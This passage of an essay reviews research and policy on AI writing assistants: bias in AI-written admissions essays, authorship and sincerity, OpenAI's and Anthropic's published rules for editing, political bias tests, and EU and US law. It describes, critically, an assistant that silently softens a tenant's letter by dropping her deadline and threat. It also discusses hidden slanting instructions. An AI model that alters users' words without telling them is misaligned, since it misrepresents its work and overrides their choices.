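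The researchers identified features that differed between groups of applicants and checked which group the AI essays were closer to. Thirty-seven features separated students with a college-educated parent from those without one. The AI essays were closer to the first group on 76% to 81% of these features, compared with about 50% expected from a model with no leaning. They were also closer to applicants from areas with more friendships across class lines (80% to 92% of features) and to men (66% to 79%).

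The result for gender is inconsistent. Alvero and colleagues used all the features together to match each AI essay with the most similar human one. In the University of California pool, which was 62% female, women had written 72% of the matches for GPT-3.5 and 45% of those for GPT-4. Parental education made almost no difference in that pool but a clear one at the private university, where at least 93% of the matched writers had a college-educated parent, compared with 80% of all applicants.

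The AI essays also varied less than the human ones, and on many features they differed more from every group of applicants than the groups did from each other. A model therefore writes in a narrow style of its own, which is only somewhat closer to a privileged student's than to other people's.

A later paper, *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025), tested several models and found a similar pattern. A classifier trained on real essays attributed 74% to 90% of the AI essays to students with college-educated parents. Another classifier attributed 60% to 95% of them to private-school students, although 85% of the real applicants had attended public schools. But the essays from every model except GPT-4o more often resembled those of applicants with below-median grades.

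Telling the model about an applicant's background did little to fix this when Alvero, Lee and two colleagues tested it in *Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* (2025), with eight models and essays by 30,000 applicants. This makes sense, because a model can learn very little about how someone writes from knowing that they are the first in their family to go to college. It could learn much more from the applicant's own draft.

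### What happens to applicants who use AI

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. In 2025, 56% of applicants (69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones) submitted at least one essay that a commercial detector classified as mainly AI-written. The detector flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT.

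All these applicants had signed a statement that they hadn't used generative AI. An AI-drafted essay sent with that statement misrepresents who wrote it, even if everything in it is true of the applicant.

Application essays improved after ChatGPT's release, mostly in grammar, style and clarity. They improved less in substance, which included the applicant's voice and commitment to public service. Even so, each AI-written essay was associated with a chance of admission 1.5 percentage points lower than that of similar applicants. Among applicants whose essays were also equally good, the gap was 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 points for the typical AI user, who sent two or three. Admissions officers had no detection software, but in a test they could often tell which essays were AI-written, and they gave lower scores to essays they suspected. The researchers adjusted for hundreds of details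 in the applications, but AI users may have differed in ways the applications don't show.

Applicants with less money may lose more by using AI in their essays. In *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of AI text in essays sent to a selective American university. In 2024 it averaged about 10% for applicants who received a fee waiver for financial need and 8% for the rest. In their model, a ten-percentage-point increase in AI text was associated with about 16% lower odds of admission for applicants with a fee waiver and 9% lower odds for the others.

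These figures may not reflect a penalty for AI. The same method estimated the AI share at 3% to 5% in earlier years, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, so it must count some human writing as AI. If that writing is conventional and a little dull, its authors might have done worse anyway.

### Profiles and smart replies

Software was suggesting how people should describe themselves before ChatGPT existed. *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (2024) lists an experiment with GPT-2, a much weaker OpenAI model, in which people wrote introductions for online profiles. The researchers had trained the model to favor certain topics in its suggestions, and people who accepted them changed what they wrote about themselves. A profile has room for only a few facts, so a suggested line about hiking can take the place of something that matters more to the writer.

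Smart replies are the short answers that email and messaging apps let people send with a tap. *Large Language Model Use Impact Locus of Control* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Hohenstein and colleagues as evidence that AI suggestions tend to be positive, and warns that writing with them might weaken people's sense of self. A cheerful reply is harmless when the question is about lunch, but during a quarrel, someone who is still upset may find no option that expresses it and tap the friendly one because that is quicker than typing.

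### "The words were his own"

Some people argue that we make words our own by choosing and approving them. A son who buys a birthday card can sincerely feel the affection in its verse, and a president can sincerely support the policy in a speech someone else wrote. Many of the people in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026), a study of AI in romantic communication, reason this way. They say that sincerity depends on authentic feeling, not authentic phrasing.

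AI-drafted messages differ from cards and speeches in what the recipient knows. A mother can see that the verse in her card is printed, and most people know that presidents have speechwriters. But someone who receives an affectionate text usually assumes that the sender wrote it. In the same study, a Reddit user complains about a man who sent AI love notes and "let you believe the words were his own". Some couples avoid this problem by never hiding their use of AI.

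Telling the recipient that AI helped write a message avoids deceiving them, but the message may then mean less to them. According to *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), people learn less about a sender's moral character from a message labeled as AI-assisted. A preprinted greeting card has the same limitation, which is why people often add a few lines by hand.

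Buying a card also involves more choice than approving a draft often does. The son picked his card over a rack of others, and his choice reflects something about him and his mother. A person who asks an AI for a message and sends the first version has chosen only whether to send it.

*The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) reports an experiment in which people who had ChatGPT write the first draft of an argumentative essay felt less ownership of it than people who wrote alone or had ChatGPT polish their own draft. This suggests that approving a text isn't enough to make it feel like one's own, though a feeling of ownership doesn't prove that the text is accurate.

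### Finding the words

Others argue that people work out what they think and feel by looking for the words. Someone apologizing for being late may realize, halfway through writing, that they are really sorry for lying about the reason. A fluent AI draft about lateness could end the search before they realize this. The interviews by Bhat and colleagues support this concern, since writers who saw suggestions spent their time judging them rather than looking for their own ideas.

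*Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of AI help with writing that is mainly meant to benefit the writer. Its 401 participants wrote about things they were grateful for or wrote a letter thanking someone. Half had an assistant that suggested wording when they stopped typing for about a second. When one person typed "Dear Baba, I just wanted to start off by saying", it offered "thank you for always being there for me." The other half had an assistant that only asked questions, such as how a friendship had influenced the writer's experience of a hobby.

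People did not have to find every word themselves to feel the benefit, since those with suggested wording gained no less than the others. Most measures of well-being improved in all groups, and positive feelings rose more with suggested wording than with questions. An AI model rated how much people disclosed about themselves, and its ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of help.

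People who answered the questions felt more strongly that the text was their own work than people who were given suggested wording. Among those given suggested wording, the people who accepted more of it felt less in control. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) reports that using AI in creative work reduced people's sense of authenticity and their feelings of love.

The gratitude experiment is a mild test of the theory. Every participant had AI help, so Bui and colleagues can't say whether people would have gained more by writing alone. Participants also wrote their own letters, with suggestions along the way, and already knew they were grateful. An apology or a breakup message would be a harder test, because the writer may not yet know what they want to say.

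Whether an AI-drafted letter still speaks for its author therefore depends partly on when the author asks for help. A woman who has already decided to end a relationship can check a kinder wording against her reasons. But if a man asks what to say before he knows what he feels, he may approve every sentence and realize a week later that he didn't mean it.

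## What should an assistant preserve, and who decides?

Even a writer who knows exactly what they want to say can lose part of it when they ask an assistant for better wording. People who worry that assistants steer writers want an assistant to keep the writer's position and emphasis unless the writer asks for a change. People who think assistants help writers say what they mean would let the assistant change more, since the writer can reject the result. People who think influence is unavoidable want to know who set the assistant's defaults and want them made public.

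Some of the defaults are already public. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document on how their models should behave, and use it in training.

### What the two companies promise

OpenAI announced the current version of its Model Spec in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

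*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, lists an OpenAI rule from early 2025 that models should comply with requests to transform restricted or sensitive user-supplied content. The rule covers whether a model should work on an unpleasant text, but not how much of the text it should preserve.

OpenAI also wants models to approach questions objectively. Newsroom America reports that this is still one of the stronger defaults. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one based on a guess about what they want to hear.

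Objectivity is harder to apply to an edit than to an answer. A union's leaflet is deliberately one-sided, so a model that balanced it would defeat its purpose. The sensible reading of objectivity for an editor is that the model should preserve the writer's slant and add none of its own.

The 2026 revision drops most of the detailed guidance on style and instead has the assistant adapt its style to what people prefer. That could cause trouble, because writers in the experiments by Röttger and colleagues often preferred paragraphs that made them seem more extreme, even though they generally said they didn't want that change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that the deleted material included instructions to love humanity and be curious, which he does not regard as matters of style.

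Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment than on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and uses editing as an example. A person who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so substantive edits to its content would be too liberal.

On contested political questions, Askell and colleagues want Claude by default to be even-handed,用 neutral terms rather than loaded ones, and keep its opinions to itself. They also want it to encourage independent thinking, partly because a model that talks with so many people could shift opinion across society. But neutral terms are better suited to Claude's own answers than to other people's letters. If an assistant changed "unborn child" to "fetus" in a campaigner's letter, it would remove part of the argument.

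Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

### A harsh letter, made more professional

Suppose a tenant writes to her landlord: "You told me on March 4 that a contractor was coming. Nobody came, because you were lying. My daughter has slept in a moldy bedroom for three months because you are too greedy to fix it. If it isn't fixed by June 1, I will report you to the city." She asks an assistant to make this more professional.

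One assistant returns: "I am writing to follow up on the mold in my daughter's bedroom. I understand that scheduling can be difficult, and I would appreciate an update at your earliest convenience." Another returns: "On March 4 you told me that a contractor was coming. Nobody came. My daughter has slept in a moldy bedroom for three months. If you have not fixed it by June 1, I will report you to the city."

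The first version fails under both documents because it drops the deadline and the threat, and adds sympathy for the landlord that the tenant never expressed. By Anthropic's standard, this is far too liberal an interpretation of the request.

Askell and colleagues ask Claude to consider the goal behind a request, which might justify the softer letter if the tenant's real goal is a repair and politeness will get her one sooner. They also want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Claude can say that it disagrees with an approach, but should then help in the way the person wants.

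OpenAI discusses almost the same case in a passage of the new Spec that Mowshowitz quotes. Under the Spec, the model can point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat this prediction as "a decision the user has already made". So the assistant could warn the tenant that the landlord may react badly, but it shouldn't soften her letter without telling her.

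The second version is better, but it also leaves something out. "Nobody came" is a complaint about a missed appointment, while "you were lying" accuses the landlord of deceit. Neither document settles whether that accusation is part of the tone, which she asked to change, or part of the content, which she didn't. This is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in such cases.

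Askell and colleagues want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but asking about every phrase would be tiresome. The assistant could instead return the second version and briefly tell the tenant that it removed the accusations of lying and greed and can restore either one, so she knows what she is approving.

### Who can change the defaults

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks the instructions a model receives. The company's own fixed rules come first, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the model, and then those from users. Below these are defaults of two strengths. A "user-level" default holds unless a user or developer explicitly overrides it, whereas a hint in the conversation is enough to override a "guideline". Mowshowitz reports that this system is fundamentally unchanged in the 2026 version.

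OpenAI makes objectivity a user-level default, so a developer can override it in instructions that users may never see. OpenAI says it will not allow its models to be used for manipulation at scale, but to enforce this against a developer who slants the output, it would have to detect the slant and decide that it amounts to manipulation.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company never to use system messages to "intentionally compromise objectivity" in its own products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages business customers to follow the same principles but doesn't require it. The commitment covers only intentional bias, and an instruction can favor one side without its author knowing, as may have happened with Grok on X.

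Anthropic similarly tells Claude to follow unusual instructions from operators, the companies that build on its models, if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason. But operators can't remove every protection or have Claude manipulate users against their interests. An instruction to keep emails cheerful would easily meet these conditions, while a secret instruction to favor fracking should not. A recruitment firm's instruction to make every job ad sound inclusive falls somewhere in between.

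OpenAI says it leaves so much to others because training models to obey or ignore instructions based on its own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good argument against overruling users, but it is less persuasive about defaults. Most people never change defaults, so whoever sets them has already chosen for those people.

Publishing the rules lets outsiders object, provided they can understand them. Anthropic says it wrote the constitution mainly for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany replies that if Anthropic considers the document inaccessible to the public, it should have produced a version people could use.

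### Political bias tests and what they leave out

In October 2025 OpenAI published a test of political bias with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The prompts ranged from neutral questions to angry ones written from the left or the right. An AI grader scored the answers for faults such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, or amplifying the slant of the question. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 real ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias.

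Anthropic's test, published a month later, used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides. For example, one request might be for an argument in favor of the Democratic approach to healthcare and the other for an argument in favor of the Republican approach. A Claude model graded whether both requests received equally thorough and willing help. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89% for GPT-5.

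Anthropic's test is closer to everyday writing help because it includes prompts for persuasive essays. But both tests evaluate text the model writes from a prompt, so neither measures which way the model's edits shift a user's own draft.

A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence of how a model edits. A model could write equally strong essays for and against gun control and still make every letter it edits on the subject slightly more favorable to gun control. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models' stated opinions only partly predict how their edits lean.

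Developers could adapt the paired method by having the model polish equally firm letters for and against a policy, then asking readers how firmly each letter argues before and after. If the letters in favor stayed as firm but the letters against became less firm, the model would have failed, even if its answers to questions were balanced.

### Remedies and what they ask of people

Warnings about bias did not measurably protect writers' opinions in the co-writing experiments, and training a model to match the writer's stance removed only about half of the exaggeration. The other remedies divide the work differently among the writer, the model's developer, and the writing platform.

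| Remedy | Writer | Developer | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show every change | Reads each change and accepts or rejects it | Trains the model to make small, separate edits | Displays the original beside the new version |
| Offer criticism in place of text | Does the rewriting | Trains the model to comment without supplying wording | Offers a mode that produces no finished text |
| Draft first, consult the assistant after | Writes a complete version alone | Nothing new | Holds back suggestions until there is a draft |
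| Learn the writer's own style | Shares earlier writing | Builds a model that adapts to each person | Protects the writing and shows what the system has inferred |
| Publish hidden instructions | Nothing | Publishes its own instructions | Publishes the instructions it adds |

The best evidence for showing users every change is the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, in which a résumé tool that showed jobseekers each correction it suggested raised hiring. But the tool removed few errors, which may mean that many people ignored its suggestions.

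This remedy works better for corrections than for rewrites. When an assistant has replaced every sentence, a display of the changes just shows two different letters side by side. The assistant would help more by listing changes to facts, demands and firmness separately from changes to punctuation. The tenant could then see that the assistant had dropped her June deadline, which is easy to miss in a smooth new version.

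In the experiment by Bui and colleagues, writers felt more ownership when the assistant only asked questions, which is close to offering criticism instead of text, than when it suggested wording. But questions also direct a writer's attention, so they can influence what the text covers. They also do little for writers who know what they mean but lack the English to say it, and these are the writers assistants help most.

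Writing a draft before using AI has the most direct support. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, AI help changed readers' impressions about half as much when the model worked from the writer's full paragraph. Drafting first isn't enough by itself, since most of those writers still preferred the AI version to their own. It also gives up much of the time AI saves, so people with a deadline will be tempted to skip it.

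An assistant that learns the writer's style might keep the contractions and blunt openings that general models remove. FAVoR showed that this is technically possible. But writers want to preserve more than style, and an assistant that imitated the tenant's short sentences perfectly could still leave out her threat.

Personalization can also add a hidden influence. The 2026 Model Spec has a section on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI wants the model to avoid overgeneralizing from this information and to use it silently or naturally where possible. Silent use is pleasant in conversation, but when the model helps with a letter, the writer may not know that the wording is gentle because of an old remark about hating conflict.

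Publishing an assistant's hidden instructions requires nothing from writers, and it works even if hardly any of them read the instructions, because researchers can read them, as they did with Grok's. But publishing them can't reveal a slant that comes from training.

### Whether EU law covers this influence

Tsirtsis and colleagues, who include the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, argue that biasing users' posts in this way is legal in the European Union. They examine the AI Act, which regulates AI models and systems, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines.

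Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' training and testing, and to tell companies that build on them about their capabilities and limitations. It is unclear whether this includes testing for a lean in edited text. Article 55 also requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act's examples of these risks include illegal, false or discriminatory content spread at scale, which probably doesn't cover a polished post that leans slightly toward gun control.

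Annex III of the EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is intended to influence an election or how people vote. A button that improves posts isn't intended for that, so Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that the strict rules for high-risk systems don't apply to it.

Under Article 50, organizations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A press office that skims an AI draft and approves it might therefore not have to tell its readers. The exception rests on the assumption that review makes the text the organization's own, which is doubtful given how little many people change in AI drafts.

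The same article requires developers to mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it. It exempts tools that assist with standard editing, or that don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. A company that relies on the second exemption needs to know whether its assistant changes meaning, and the essay study by Abdulhai and colleagues suggests that this depends on what the user asks for.

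The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data. Article 34 lists the risks, which include negative effects on freedom of expression, civic discourse and elections. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would treat biased edits as one of these risks, because no one has yet shown that such edits cause these effects, and the edits are not false or misleading enough to count as disinformation.

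The wording of Article 34 also supports a broader reading. It treats foreseeable effects on civic discourse as a separate risk, even if nothing false is said, and it covers risks from the design of a platform's own algorithmic systems, such as a button that rewrites users' posts. On this reading, a large platform should at least test whether the button favors one side. But the DSA would still not cover an assistant in a word processor, which is neither a platform nor a search engine.

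The AI Act's ban on manipulation could also apply, though Tsirtsis and colleagues don't discuss it. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

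An assistant with a secret political slant is the strongest candidate for this ban. Its users mostly don't object to the slant, their stated opinions shift, and because the ban includes the word "effect", a regulator wouldn't have to prove what the company intended. The main obstacle is the requirement of significant harm. A half-point shift on a survey about standardized testing is hard to describe as significant harm, and a change of opinion isn't yet a decision. The case against an ordinary assistant with an unintended lean is even weaker, because it may not use a manipulative technique at all.

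The claim that the law has a gap is therefore convincing for ordinary editing tools but less certain for deliberate slants and large platforms. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* makes the moderate claim that the two laws do not directly address this kind of influence. The paper's own conclusion that existing rules are "powerless" is stronger than its legal analysis, which mostly finds them unclear or unlikely to apply.

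Enforcement is a separate problem. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a report that all the platforms had withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to support an independent body that would give researchers access to data. A voluntary EU code for developers goes further on hidden instructions. According to the Wikipedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*, companies that sign it must provide their model's system prompt and a specification of how the model should behave. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the signatories. But this information goes to the EU's AI Office rather than the public, and it doesn't include the instructions that another company adds when it builds a writing tool.

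### Ideological neutrality in US government AI

A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, required federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

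The order prohibits developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A developer can meet the second condition by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. In this respect, the order comes close to the view that influence should be chosen openly.

But it covers only intentional judgments. The leans that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured mostly seem accidental, so a model could push every text it edits the same way and still comply. Agencies that draft regulations with AI, as the Department of Transportation plans to, would need to test the model's edits to find out whether it does this.

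The order is also not neutral about which judgments cause concern, since it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. The assistant that Liu and colleagues built to suggest competence words for women would probably violate the order if an agency used it without telling the agency's managers. The same suggestions could be allowed if the managers could read the instructions or had asked for that kind of help.
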